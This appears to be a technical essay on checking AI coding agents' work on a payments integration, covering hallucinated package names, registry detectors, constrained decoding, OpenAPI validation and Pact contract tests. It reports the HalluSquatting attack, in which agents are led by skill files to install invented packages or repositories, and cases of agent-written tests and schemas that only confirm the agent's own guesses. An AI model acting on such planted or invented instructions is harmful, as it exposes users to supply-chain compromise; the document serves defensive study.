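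One invented package name spread without any attacker. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, January 2026) reports that 237 code repositories told agents to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist until Eriksen registered the name. It blends the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced it to a single change from October 2025 that added 47 model-written "skills", which are files of instructions for agents. Other developers copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese, without noticing that the package did not exist.

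After Eriksen published an empty placeholder, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four a day after that. He attributes the later ones to agents following the instructions, because downloads of other unclaimed names normally stop after the first day. This is a reasonable inference, but download counts don't identify who is downloading. An agent that read one of these files would have seemed to be consulting an outside source, but the file contained another model's guess.

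Documentation by a provider's own developers is better evidence, but it can still be wrong. Eriksen recalls in *npx Confusion* that the instructions for the database library MikroORM included running a package that did not exist on npm.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), by researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, extends the idea beyond packages. In the attack it describes, called HalluSquatting, the invented names are those of code repositories and add-ons for AI assistants. The highest rate of invented repositories in the researchers' tests was 85%, according to Tom's Hardware. An agent should therefore confirm the origin of anything it downloads, including code that doesn't come from a package registry.

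### Screening packages that exist

Since a lookup can't distinguish the right package from a wrong one with the same name, several defences check the package's record. The simplest is to require a minimum age. An attacker who registers an invented name starts with a new package, and a waiting period gives others time to report it. But a patient attacker can wait too, and `tabula` would pass any age limit.

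Provenance is evidence of where a package came from, such as a verified link between a release and the repository that produced it. It helps only if the developer knows which repository to expect, because an attacker can link a malicious package to a repository of their own. The mechanism can also fail, and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw in the system that npm uses to tie releases to their source.

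*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combines a PyPI lookup with a statistical classifier. If PyPI returns 404, the detector checks a short table of import names such as `cv2` and rejects the name if it isn't there. If PyPI returns 200, the classifier scores the package on ten features, including its number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. The detector queries PyPI before checking the table because an attacker could register a package called `cv2`. If it checked the table first, it would approve the name because `opencv-python` is genuine, and the installer would then fetch the attacker's package.

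Raj and Sahu ran the detector on 300 prompts with a small Llama model and, when that failed, a larger one. It flagged 179 package references, and half of those names existed on PyPI. They conclude that a lookup alone would miss half of the problem, which is probably an overestimate. At least 54 of the roughly 90 flags on existing names were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula` and three others that are also the correct import names of well-known packages. The paper doesn't separate import statements from installation commands, so many of these flags may have been on correct code. If so, this is the same error that Churilov had to remove from his own results.

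The classifier with its full set of features did no better than a rule that used only the maintainer count and the GitHub link, although each test contained at most 12 invented names. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against attackers who do. They also expect it to flag genuine new packages for months. Switching to the larger Llama model rarely helped. It failed on 71 of the 85 prompts that the smaller one had failed on, often inventing the same names. This is another common-mode error, since the two models share much of their training.

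The detector that Hillah and colleagues built gives a probability instead of a verdict. Each rule starts with an estimate in the form of a Beta distribution, Beta(*α*, *β*), whose mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The two numbers act like counts of earlier cases in which the rule was right and wrong. A 404 starts at Beta(98, 2), or 98%. A package less than 180 days old with no named author starts at Beta(3, 7), or 30%. If reviewers later confirm *s* of a rule's warnings and reject *f*, the estimate becomes:

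(*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *s* + *f*)

One rejected warning lowers the second rule from 30% to 27%, and 20 rejections in a row lower it to 10%. The first rule starts with ten times as many imaginary cases, so it changes much more slowly. A company can then, for example, block anything above 90% and send anything between 20% and 90% to a person.

On the 1,734 programs in the study, the rules about age and authorship added ten warnings to those from the registry lookup. All ten concerned two packages that the prompts had named, and the researchers did not determine whether either was malicious. The study therefore shows how such warnings could work in practice, but not whether they catch attackers. The 30% is the researchers' own judgement, not a measured rate.

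Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, prevent the false name from appearing at all. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible token *v* a score *ℓ*(*v*), which determines the chance of choosing it. PackMonitor watches for the command `pip install` in a block of code. From that point it works out the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI, and changes the probabilities to:

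P(*v*) = exp(*ℓ*(*v*)) / Σ exp(*ℓ*(*u*)) if *v* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise, where the sum runs over every *u* in *A*

The model can end a package name only when it matches a complete name on the list. One of the paper's examples is `google-protobuf`, which a model may suggest because Python programs import `google.protobuf`. No package has that name, so at some point PackMonitor removes every token that leads to it, and the model has to continue towards a real one.

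PackMonitor reduced the share of invented packages in five small open models' installation commands from between 3% and 8% to zero, and added at most about 0.6 seconds to each answer. The zero follows from its design, which allows only the names of existing packages. But Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the substituted packages were the right ones. An invented name normally produces a 404 error, so the agent can detect the mistake. PackMonitor replaces that name with an existing package's, which may be unrelated or malicious, and the agent gets no error. PackMonitor accepts a short list of approved packages, which would reduce this danger.

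The method also requires access to the model's token scores, so customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't use it. So far it has covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not the dependency files that coding agents often edit.

None of these defences provides the name of the package that ExamplePay publishes, which would settle the question. The natural place to find that name is ExamplePay's own website, and the registry can then confirm that the package exists.

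### What the checks leave open

Some libraries have no fixed set of methods to check against. Google's general Python client for its web services builds its methods at runtime from a description of the chosen service, so a type checker that reads only the library's source can't tell real methods from invented ones. An agent can also bypass libraries and write the URL of an invented endpoint as a string, an error that only a comparison with the service's schema would reveal.

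When a library has no type declarations, a developer or an agent can write them in a separate file. If an agent declares a `create_partial` method that the library doesn't have, the type checker will still accept calls to it, because it compares the agent's code only with the agent's own declarations. Stubtest, a companion tool to mypy, can catch this by comparing the declarations with the installed library. Because these checks depend on the declaration files and the lock file, it matters who can edit them.

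A public lookup can wrongly reject or wrongly accept the name of a private package. A company's internal package is not on PyPI, so the lookup returns 404 even when the name is correct. If an outsider then publishes a package under the same name, the lookup succeeds, but some installers will fetch the outsider's package instead of the internal one. This attack, which security researchers call dependency confusion, was known before coding agents existed. The lookup has to query the registry that the project installs from.

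A method may also exist in one version of a library but not in another. Older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted `use_line_collection` as an argument to a plotting function, but the developers later removed it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give it as an example of an invented feature. A model that learned from old code will keep suggesting removed features like this one. The type check catches them only if it runs against the library version the program will use in production, and a shared lock file is the usual way to ensure that.

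Matching names and types does little to show that the code uses the right values. Suppose the agent corrects `create_partial` to `create`, and the library declares that `amount` is a whole number. The type checker will accept 2500 whether ExamplePay counts in cents or dollars, but if it counts in dollars, the code will request $2,500 for a customer who was owed $25. The type checker will also accept the idempotency key on a retry two days after ExamplePay has deleted it, because the key is still text of the right type.

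## Validating requests and responses against a schema

A type checker examines calls inside the program, but ExamplePay receives text: an HTTP method, a path, headers and a body. *Statically Checking Web API Requests in JavaScript* (Wittern, Ying and colleagues, 2017) describes code on GitHub that called `/v1/seach` in Spotify's API instead of `/v1/search`. A program can detect such errors by checking requests against a published schema, which lists the interface's paths and fields in a machine-readable form.

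### A schema for the refund service

The most common format for web API schemas is OpenAPI. An OpenAPI file lists an API's paths, the HTTP methods that each path accepts, and the requests and responses for each method. To describe the data itself it uses JSON Schema, a separate standard for the structure of JSON, the text format in which most web APIs exchange data. ExamplePay's file might describe a refund like this:

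```yaml
paths:
  /refunds:
    post:
      parameters:
        - name: Idempotency-Key
          in: header
          required: true
          schema: {type: string, maxLength: 64}
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              required: [charge, amount]
              properties:
                charge: {type: string}
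                amount: {type: integer, minimum: 1}
              additionalProperties: false
      responses:
        '201':
          description: The new refund
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: object
                required: [id, status]
                properties:
                  id: {type: string}
                  status: {enum: [pending, succeeded, failed]}
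```

*OASIS* (Mazhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a file as a set of claims that requests to the running service can confirm or contradict. It distinguishes seven kinds of claim: that a route exists, that it takes a parameter, that a field is required, that a value meets a constraint, that the service returns a certain status code, that the response contains a field, and that the request needs authentication. The fragment contains every kind except the last. None of the seven covers how long ExamplePay keeps an idempotency key, so a schema check can't catch fault (d).

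Other interfaces define their schemas with Protocol Buffers or GraphQL. With Protocol Buffers, developers describe messages in a `.proto` file, and a compiler turns the file into classes for the programs on both sides. A GraphQL service publishes a typed schema, and each client query lists the fields to return. Both are stricter about invented fields than JSON Schema is by default. A GraphQL service rejects a query that names an undeclared field, and a class generated from a `.proto` file has no undeclared fields for the agent's code to set.

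### Checking one request

The refund test never produces a request to check, because its `MagicMock` replaces ExamplePay's whole client. Schema validation needs a stand-in lower down, between the real library and the network. Suppose the agent has corrected `create_partial` to `create`, and the library passes any extra argument on to the service. The check then has five steps:

1. A stand-in for the network captures the request before it leaves the machine. It is a `POST` to `/refunds` with the key `order-17` in a header and the body `{"charge": "ch_9", "amount": 2500, "notify_customer": true}`.
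2. The validator looks for the method and path in the schema. An invented path such as `/refunds/partial` normally fails here. It would pass if the schema had a template such as `/refunds/{id}` for the same method, because `partial` could be an identifier.
3. The validator checks the parameters in the path, the query string and the headers. The key is present and short enough.
4. The validator checks the body. Both required fields are there with the right types, but the schema doesn't list `notify_customer`, and the line `additionalProperties: false` forbids unlisted fields.
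5. When a response arrives, the validator compares its status code and body with the ones that the schema declares.

Step 4 catches fault (c) only because of that one line. JSON Schema permits extra properties by default, and the `properties` list restricts only the fields it names. Without the line, the invented field would pass validation, although ExamplePay would reject it.

Providers have reasons to leave out the line that forbids extra properties. An open response schema lets them add fields later without causing errors in their customers' validators. The line is also easy to misuse. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) gives the example of a schema that combines two parts, one forbidding extra properties and the other declaring a text field called `a`. The combined schema allows no fields, not even `a`, because the first part doesn't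 take account of the second part's declarations.

The consumer's developers can avoid this problem by setting their validator to report every undeclared field in a request, even when the schema allows undeclared fields. This will cause some false alarms with services that accept free-form data.

JSON Schema is also permissive about `format`, a keyword that can describe text more precisely. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo point out that a validator has to ignore unknown format names. A field with the format `payment_card` therefore accepts any text unless a developer supplies the rule for card numbers.

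Developers can apply step 5 even without a live service by checking a mock's prepared replies against the schema. The refund test's reply, `{"id": "re_1"}`, fails because the schema also requires a `status`. In the mock benchmark by Ning and colleagues, the value to return was the hardest part of a prepared reply, and a schema can at least rule out replies with the wrong structure.

### What models got wrong from memory

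*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check to measure how well language models remember web APIs. Its benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four APIs: Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. A Gemini model wrote the tasks and the expected requests from the APIs' specifications, and the researchers then checked all of them by hand and corrected 58.

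Each model received a task as a comment in a JavaScript file, together with the first few characters of the call, and had to complete the call without documentation. The benchmark ran the resulting code with a stand-in that captured the request instead of sending it. It then compared the request with the expected one to check whether the code did the task, and with the specification to check whether the API allowed such a request.

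The results are dated because the models are from 2023 and 2024. The best open model completed 30% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 60%. Among programs that ran, the open models produced illegal URLs (ones the specification doesn't define) in 14% to 39% of cases. Even when the benchmark supplied the right URL and method, 6% to 31% of the open models' arguments were illegal.

Together, the two comparisons show how many wrong URLs a schema check alone would accept. Among the programs that ran, GPT-4o's URL was correct in 78%, illegal in 9%, and allowed by the specification but wrong for the task in the remaining 13%. For CodeT5+, one of the weakest models, that last share was 29%.

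Current agents are much stronger and can usually read the documentation, so these rates should not be applied to them. In OASIS, a more recent study of a different task, GPT-5.6 Luna drafted OpenAPI files from the source code of 30 services. The services' own lists contained about 2,200 routes, and the drafts included about 110 that were not on them. Some of these were real routes that the lists had left out.

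### Giving the model the schema

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, July 2026) tested two ways of using the schema while the model writes, again with models from 2023 and 2024.

The first is retrieval, which searches the schema for endpoints that fit the task and adds their descriptions to the prompt. Large schemas make some selection necessary. GitHub's OpenAPI file, for example, describes 1,080 operations in about 1.8 million tokens and repeats the same "not found" response 531 times, according to *LAPIS* (2026), which proposes a more compact format. In the WAPIIBench study, the retriever supplied five endpoints per task, and the right one was among them 95% of the time.

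The second is constrained decoding, which PackMonitor applies to package names. Here the permitted tokens come from the OpenAPI file. Once the model has written `axios.post(`, it can continue only with a URL that accepts `POST`, and then only with that endpoint's parameters.

Retrieval raised the open models' average share of correct calls from 13% to 22%, and constrained decoding raised it to 28%. These averages exclude models that produced no runnable code, so they don't all cover the same models. When the benchmark supplied the endpoint, retrieval made almost no difference, while constrained decoding raised the average from 26% to 57%.

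Retrieval often led models to add unnecessary parameters. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which makes responses easier for people to read and appears in every endpoint's description. The benchmark counts a call with an unnecessary parameter as wrong, though adding `opt_pretty` would do little harm in practice.

Constrained decoding eliminated illegal URLs, methods and arguments, as its design guarantees. About 81% of the constrained programs ran, but only 28% were correct, so roughly half of all answers were legal requests that did not do the task as described.

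Combining retrieval with constrained decoding gave the best single result, 67% for a DeepSeek model, but made some other models worse. GPT-4o scored 58% without either method. On 28 additional tasks from real GitHub code, the open models averaged 47% without help. Retrieval changed little on these tasks, while constrained decoding helped overall but lowered the scores of 6 of the 23 models. Constrained decoding also makes a model follow the schema's mistakes, so it can't call a real endpoint that the schema omits.

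### Testing a provider against its schema

Developers can also test the service against the schema. Schemathesis, the tool that Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo describe, generates random requests from an OpenAPI or GraphQL schema and sends them to a running service. It reports server errors, undeclared status codes, missing headers and response bodies that don't match the schema.

Schemathesis can also generate requests that violate the schema in one small way and report any that the service accepts. For ExamplePay, such a request might set the amount to 0, omit the charge or add an extra field such as `notify_customer`. If ExamplePay accepted one of these requests, its code would not match its schema, though the test alone would not show which one the developers intended.

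Microsoft's RESTler detects which requests depend on others. For example, it could detect that a charge must be created before it can be refunded. *WuppieFuzz* (2025) describes how RESTler generates requests from the OpenAPI file and finds bugs by looking for server errors and responses that don't match the file.

Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo compared eight such tools on sixteen open-source services. Schemathesis found 1.4 to 4.5 times as many distinct defects as the next best tool, depending on the service, and was the only tool that could process more than two-thirds of the services without a fatal internal error. Dygalo develops Schemathesis, so independent results carry more weight. *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025) reports experiments in which Schemathesis and RESTler both outperformed two newer tools, EmRest and LLamaRestTest.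 EmRest's developers had reported that it outperformed Schemathesis, and LLamaRestTest's developers had reported that it outperformed RESTler.

These tools are mainly for providers. A shop that sent thousands of random refund requests to its payments company might lose its account, and it would need permission to send them even in a sandbox.

A loose schema weakens tests in ways that code coverage doesn't show. In *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness*, Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä (2026) put deliberate errors into the schemas of two systems and ran Schemathesis, RESTler and EvoMaster. Removing constraints such as required fields did not reduce code coverage, but it sharply lowered the quality of the requests and responses.

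### How often schemas and services disagree

If the schema is wrong, validation can reject a correct request or accept a faulty one. In 2017, Wittern and colleagues found many wrong rejections when they compared 6,575 requests in JavaScript code with specifications maintained by volunteers. Their checker worked out the request URLs without running the code. After they set aside the checker's own mistakes, 1,216 requests did not match any endpoint in the specifications. Errors in the specifications caused 1,077 of these mismatches, and problems in the code caused the other 139. Most of the specification errors were base paths that lacked a new version number, and the volunteers had already corrected them by the time the researchers reported them.

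*Automatically Extracting Web API Specifications from HTML Documentation* (2018) reported differences between the specification and the documentation for 21 of 64 APIs. The fault-injection paper by Mazhar and colleagues cites two other studies. In one, 40% of 91 specifications led to errors when a correct client called the API, although some of those errors came from the services. The other found at least one mismatch in almost 99% of more than 1,000 specifications.

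The last figure sounds worse than it is, because a file is counted if it has even one error, and long files have many chances for one. If a file made 300 claims and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The error rate for individual claims matters more to a developer who uses only a few endpoints.

In OASIS, Mazhar and colleagues tested claims from automatically generated specifications by sending requests to the running services, then compared the results with existing reference specifications for 18 of the services. The two agreed on 6,899 claims and disagreed on 117. A person who reviewed the disagreements without knowing which side was which found the reference wrong in 107. The references were therefore right about most of what they covered, but some left out a great deal. The one for CTFd, a security competition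 platform, omitted 79 of the platform's 215 routes, so a validator using it would reject correct calls to those routes.

Other errors affect a whole API. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, generated tools for AI agents from the specifications of 77 APIs and called a sample of them. Of 2,190 calls, 524 failed, and all the failures came from 18 APIs. In 15 of those, most or all sampled calls failed because of a mistake in something every request needs, such as authentication settings. All sampled calls to Stripe and GitHub failed for this reason. Notion's specification left out a version header the service requires, and GitLab's declared a project identifier as a whole number although the service treats it as text.

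These failures are easy to notice, since the first real call exposes them. The study counted a call as successful if it completed without error, so it probably missed problems that don't cause errors, such as a wrongly described response field.

The rates were measured on different collections of APIs with different definitions of an error, so they can't be combined into one figure. A validation failure is a good reason to check the documentation or make a live call, but an agent should not change working code because of that failure alone.

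### Changes between versions of a schema

Schemas also help when an interface changes. A compatibility checker compares two versions of a schema and reports changes that could break existing consumers. The rules for requests and responses run in opposite directions. If *R* is the set of requests that a version permits and *S* the set of responses, the new version is safe when:

*R*(old) ⊆ *R*(new) and *S*(new) ⊆ *S*(old)

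The service must keep accepting every request it used to accept and must not return anything the old schema ruled out. ExamplePay could add an optional `reason` to its refund requests, but making `reason` required would break the shop's code. It could also add a `created` date to its responses, because the response schema is open. Adding an `on_hold` status would be unsafe, because the old schema allows only three values and the shop's code may not handle a fourth.

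Protocol Buffers identify fields in binary messages by number, not name, so they need an extra rule: a new field must not reuse an old field's number. Speedscale's *AI Coding Agents Break What Works* describes a coding agent breaking this rule at the company, which sells tools for replaying recorded traffic. The agent replaced a true-or-false field called `enabled` with a text field called `role` and kept its number, 2. The generated code compiled and the service's own tests passed. In production, other programs still used the old definition, and the company's dashboard showed errors on every call to one of its services.

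The safe change gives the new field a new number and reserves the old one, so that the compiler rejects any later attempt to reuse it:

```proto
message User {
  string name = 1;
  reserved 2;          // was: bool enabled
  string role = 3;
}
```

A tool that reads only the new file can't find the agent's mistake, because the new file is valid on its own. The checker also needs the previous version, which must be the one that deployed programs use. Even then, it compares only descriptions, so if ExamplePay shortened the life of its idempotency keys from 24 hours to one hour, the schema would stay the same and the checker would report nothing.

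### What a valid request can still get wrong

A request can satisfy the schema and still fail because it breaks a rule that connects its parts. For example, ExamplePay might require a `reason` for any refund over $500. JSON Schema can express some conditions like this within a single body, but OpenAPI usually describes query parameters and headers one at a time, so rules that link them tend to appear only in the text written for human readers. Maninger and colleagues found such rules in the specifications for WAPIIBench, and their automatic check could not apply them.

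A survey of 40 APIs found that four out of five had rules like these, which OpenAPI can't formally express. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) compared testing tools, including one that needed the rules as input. For that tool, the researchers studied each endpoint's parameters and added the rules to the specifications by hand.

Other rules depend on data that only the provider has. The schema requires `charge` to be text, so `ch_9` passes even if no such charge exists. An amount of 9,000 cents passes because it is a whole number, even though the order in the example came to only 8,000. OpenAPI can specify that a refund needs an access key, but not whether the shop's key may refund this particular charge.

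*Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (Ribeiro, 2026) proposes covering some of this by adding conditions to OpenAPI files, written using the API's own operations. For example, before a client adds a pet with a certain identifier, a request for that identifier should return "not found". For a refund, the condition might be that a request for the charge succeeds. A program could then check that the charge exists by making an extra call, but providers would have to write the conditions first.

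A valid response can also mislead. Part of the music server Koel returns status code 200, which normally means success, even when a request fails, and puts the error in the body. The automatic scorer in OASIS therefore counted refused requests as successes. A service may also accept a parameter and ignore it. Of 268 undocumented parameters that the scorer had confirmed because the service accepted them, a person found that 49 were wrong. An agent that tries an invented field on such a service could make the same mistake.

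### Schemas that the agent wrote

If ExamplePay published no schema, the agent could write one. The obvious source would be `refunds.py`, and the result would include this line:

```yaml
notify_customer: {type: boolean}
```

The request would then pass validation with `additionalProperties: false` set. As with type declarations that the agent wrote itself, this would show only that the agent's work is consistent with itself. The schema would still catch later accidental changes, such as a misspelled field name. But if the agent had also listed `notify_customer` as required, the schema would reject a corrected request that left the field out.

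Instructing the agent to work from ExamplePay's documentation would be better, but the agent might still fill gaps with guesses. Mastouri and colleagues had a language model repair faulty specifications using the providers' documentation. The repairs raised the share of successful calls from 76% to 94%. But for two of the seven specifications with a faulty base address, the documentation did not contain the real one. The model inserted a made-up placeholder in each instead of leaving the problem open, and both files were still valid OpenAPI.

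Even the provider's source code is not enough to write a complete schema. In OASIS, drafts written from source code alone included, on average, about 74% of the response fields that the services returned. For Koel the figure was about 1%, because code can return a whole database record without naming its fields. The average rose to 98% after an agent sent requests to the running services and the tool corrected the drafts. The shop has neither ExamplePay's source code nor a disposable copy of the service to experiment on, so a schema its agent writes will probably be less complete than those drafts.

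## Contract tests between consumer and provider

ExamplePay's developers have the source code and can run as many disposable copies of the service as they like. Consumer-driven contract testing uses this access. The shop's tests produce a file of the requests its code sends and the responses it needs, and ExamplePay's developers replay those requests against their own code.

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) illustrates the idea with a product search service. Each result has five fields, one of which shows whether the product is in stock. The provider wants to drop that field because filling it requires a slow call to an old inventory system. Neither of the service's two consumers uses the field, but removing it would break both, because they check every response against the full schema.

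Robinson proposes that each consumer check only the fields it uses and give those checks to the provider, which runs them as tests. The provider then has to keep every field that at least one consumer needs and can change the rest. In the example, one consumer uses four fields and the other uses three of the same four. Neither uses the stock field, so the provider can remove it.

Robinson wanted to protect working consumers from changes by the provider. When an agent has just written an integration, the same tests can expose mistaken assumptions about the provider, even if the provider has not changed.

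### A refund contract that the provider replays

The most popular tool for this is Pact, which a team at an Australian property website first wrote in 2013. Suppose again that the agent has corrected `create_partial` to `create`, and that ExamplePay's library passes any extra argument on to the service. The consumer's half of the test then has five steps, following Pact's description:

1. The agent registers an expected request and a prepared response with a mock server that Pact runs.
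2. The test calls `refund_part` with ExamplePay's real client library, pointed at the mock server.
3. The mock server compares the request it receives with the expected one. If they match, it returns the prepared response.
4. The test checks that `refund_part` handled the response correctly.
5. Pact writes the interaction to a contract file.

Slightly simplified, the file looks like this:

```json
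{
  "consumer": {"name": "shop"},
  "provider": {"name": "ExamplePay"},
  "interactions": [{
    "description": "a partial refund",
    "providerState": "charge ch_9 exists, with 8000 cents paid",
    "request": {
      "method": "POST",
      "path": "/refunds",
      "headers": {"Idempotency-Key": "order-17"},
      "body": {"charge": "ch_9", "amount": 2500, "notify_customer": true}
    },
    "response": {
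      "status": 201,
      "body": {"id": "re_1"},
      "matchingRules": {"$.body.id": {"match": "type"}}
    }
  }]
}
```

Fault (b), the missing method, would have stopped the test at step 2 because the request goes through the real library. Pact's guidance is not to use a generic HTTP client for the test's requests. A generic client would bypass the shop's own code, and the file could then contain requests that the shop never sends.

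ExamplePay runs the provider's half of the test. The `providerState` line describes the data that must exist before the request arrives, so ExamplePay's developers write short setup code that puts a charge, `ch_9`, into their test database. Pact then sends the request from the file. ExamplePay's code rejects the `notify_customer` field and returns an error instead of status 201. The verification fails and exposes fault (c), although nobody at either company had suspected that field.

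After the agent removes the field from both the code and the contract, verification passes. ExamplePay's response also contains a `status` field that is not in the contract, but Pact only requires the response to include what the consumer expects.

A successful replay applies to one version of the shop's code and one version of ExamplePay's. The Pact Broker, a server that both companies can reach, stores the contract files and the result for each pair of versions. Before a release, the shop's developers run the command `can-i-deploy`, which looks up whether the new version is compatible with its providers. If it isn't, their release script stops.

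Pact's *FAQ* points out that the release is safe only if the replay used the provider version that is in production. Suppose ExamplePay's developers had added a `notify_customer` field in version 41 while the live service still ran version 40. A replay on version 41 would pass, and the shop's first real refund would fail.

### The same contract without the provider

Now suppose that ExamplePay doesn't replay its customers' contracts. The consumer's test still passes, and Pact writes the same file. The agent wrote both the code and the expected request, so `notify_customer` appears in the same place in both, and the mock server returns the response the agent prepared, with status 201. Like the `MagicMock` test, this test shows only that the agent's work is consistent with itself, although it makes the call through the real library and its format looks more official.

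The broker would have no verification result for this contract, so `can-i-deploy` would block the release. A shop whose provider never replays contracts would have to switch that check off. The agent could instead write a fake ExamplePay and replay the contract against it, but the result would add no new evidence. Pact uses the phrase "marking your own exam" for a related shortcut, in which developers generate the contract file from a schema instead of from the consumer's tests.

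Most outside companies will probably behave like this second ExamplePay. Robinson limited the pattern to a single enterprise or a closed community of services. The developers of the British government's website, for example, use it between their own applications, as *Pact Testing* describes.

Scale is one obstacle to using contract tests for a public service. Pact advises against them when a provider has too many consumers to stay in direct contact with. A payments company with 50,000 customers, each contributing 20 interactions, would have to replay a million requests before every release. A failed replay also shows up in the provider's build even when the consumer is wrong, so a customer's agent could delay the company's release by inventing a field. Pact has since added a setting that prevents this for new contracts. But a provider that accepts a contract must still keep meeting it, and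 it has little reason to take on that obligation for each small customer.

Preparing the data is another obstacle, because only ExamplePay's developers can put `ch_9` straight into their database. The shop could replay its own contract on ExamplePay's sandbox, after creating a charge through the same API that it wants to test. Pact warns that this makes the tests slower and more brittle, but accepts it where the alternatives are worse. The replay would in effect be a live run that takes its requests from a contract file. It would catch fault (c), because ExamplePay's own code would answer those requests.

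### Comparing a contract with a published schema

PactFlow, a commercial version of the Pact Broker, offers "bi-directional" contract testing, which compares the consumer's contract with the provider's OpenAPI file without running the provider. A shop could do this with ExamplePay's published file, without help from ExamplePay. The comparison would catch fault (c), provided the schema contains `additionalProperties: false`.

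Symbols make the difference from a replay easier to see. Let *q* be the request in the contract, *r* the part of the response the consumer needs, *s* the prepared state and *P* the running provider. As before, *R* and *S* are the requests and responses the schema permits.

- Replay: *P*(*q*, *s*) contains *r*.
- Comparison: *q* is in *R*, and every response in *S* with the expected status code contains the fields in *r*.

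The comparison doesn't involve *P*, so it can't detect differences between ExamplePay's code and its schema. It also leaves out *s*, so it can't cover anything that depends on stored data. PactFlow expects providers to check their services against their schemas with a tool of their choice, but a customer can't tell how well an outside provider does this.

The contract adds to ordinary schema validation by recording which response fields the shop uses. When ExamplePay publishes a new schema, the shop can repeat the comparison to see whether any of the changes affect it.

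### Provider states and matching rules

Whether a contract test catches fault (d), the belief that a repeated request can never refund twice, depends on the provider state. Pact treats every interaction as independent, so a contract can't contain a refund followed by its repeat. The agent would have to describe the repeat as a single request with a state such as "refund re_1 exists, with the key order-17". ExamplePay's setup code would probably create that refund moments before Pact replays the request. The key would still be valid, so ExamplePay would return the original refund and the contract would pass despite the fault.

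The state "refund re_1 exists, with the key order-17, from 25 hours ago" would expose the fault, but an agent that believes repeats are always safe has no reason to specify the refund's age. A developer at ExamplePay who read a state without an age might ask about it, and such exchanges are part of the method's value. Pact describes a contract as the starting point of a collaboration between the two teams.

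Even with the right state, the wrong matching rule could hide the fault. The rule in the file above compares the refund's identifier by type, so any text passes. This works for a first refund because ExamplePay creates a new identifier each time, so an exact comparison would fail on correct code. For the repeat, the contract has to require exactly `re_1`. The type rule would also accept `re_2`, which would show that ExamplePay had paid the customer a second time.

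Rules can also be too strict. Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* recommends making tests as loose as possible while still preventing provider changes that would break the consumer. If an agent copied a complete sample response into the contract, ExamplePay could no longer remove a field that the shop never reads, which is the problem Robinson set out to solve.

Pact deliberately has no way to mark a response field as optional. In an example from its FAQ, a consumer accepts a `name` that may be missing, while the provider calls the field `firstname`. If the contract allowed `name` to be missing, every replay would pass and the consumer would never receive a name. Pact therefore requires one example with the field and another without it. It treats lists similarly, because an empty list in the test data would pass without any check on the items.

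Contract tests are limited because a contract consists of examples, whereas a schema covers every permitted value. If the shop's contract contains one refund with the status `succeeded`, it will still pass after ExamplePay adds the status `on_hold`. Comparing the old and new schemas would reveal that change, so the two methods complement each other.

### Side effects and messages

A replay checks the provider's response, not whether the provider carried out the request. If ExamplePay returned status 201 and a valid identifier but never moved any money, the contract would pass. Pact leaves that check to the provider's functional tests. Microsoft's *Consumer-driven Contract Testing (CDC)* gives similar advice about the consumer's business logic.

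This matters most for services that accept a request immediately and process it later. Suppose ExamplePay queued each refund request without validating the body and replied that the refund was pending. The replay would then pass even with `notify_customer` in the request, but the refund would fail later. In such cases, Pact recommends a separate contract between the consumer and the system that processes the queue.

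For messages, Pact covers only the content. If ExamplePay announced failed refunds through a queue, the shop's test would pass a sample message to the function that handles these announcements. ExamplePay's test would run the function that produces them and compare the result with the sample. Pact does not imitate the queue, so these tests can't show whether the shop correctly handles a message that arrives twice or out of order.

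### How many faults contract tests find

There is little measured evidence on contract tests. The earliest detailed study is *Consumer-Driven Contract Tests for Microservices*, a 2019 case study by Lehvä, Mäkitalo and Mikkonen. According to *Testing Microservice Integration with Consumer-Driven Contract Tests* (Quast, 2022), Lehvä and colleagues added contract tests to an existing system of small services that communicate over HTTP, then planted integration faults to compare how well different kinds of tests revealed them. The case study supports using contract tests in place of some integration tests, but not as a check on functional behaviour. Most of the adoption time went into learning the method, and the consumer's side took more work than the provider's.

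Schwarz, Quast and Riehle (2025), in *Ensuring Syntactic Interoperability Using Consumer-Driven Contract Testing*, used the same approach on an open-source data system from their own research group. Over three months they wrote Pact tests for several of its connections, and they planted 53 faults to see what the tests would find:

| Planted faults | Number | Caught | Would need extra tests | Missed |
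|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's side | 19 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Provider's side | 23 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| HTTP details, such as paths and headers | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 36 | 5 | 12 |

The paper reports a detection rate of 41 out of 53 faults (77%), but five of those 41 would have needed tests the team had not written. The existing tests caught 36 (68%). Many of those detections also depend on some consumer using the affected field or endpoint. Eleven of the 12 missed faults changed the range of values a field or parameter could take, which a contract with one example value rarely reveals.

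The researchers derived the faults systematically from a list of possible changes, so the percentages don't reflect how often each kind of fault occurs in practice. The lead author was one of the project's core developers. Still, the results are encouraging for faults like (c), because the tests did well on everything except value ranges.

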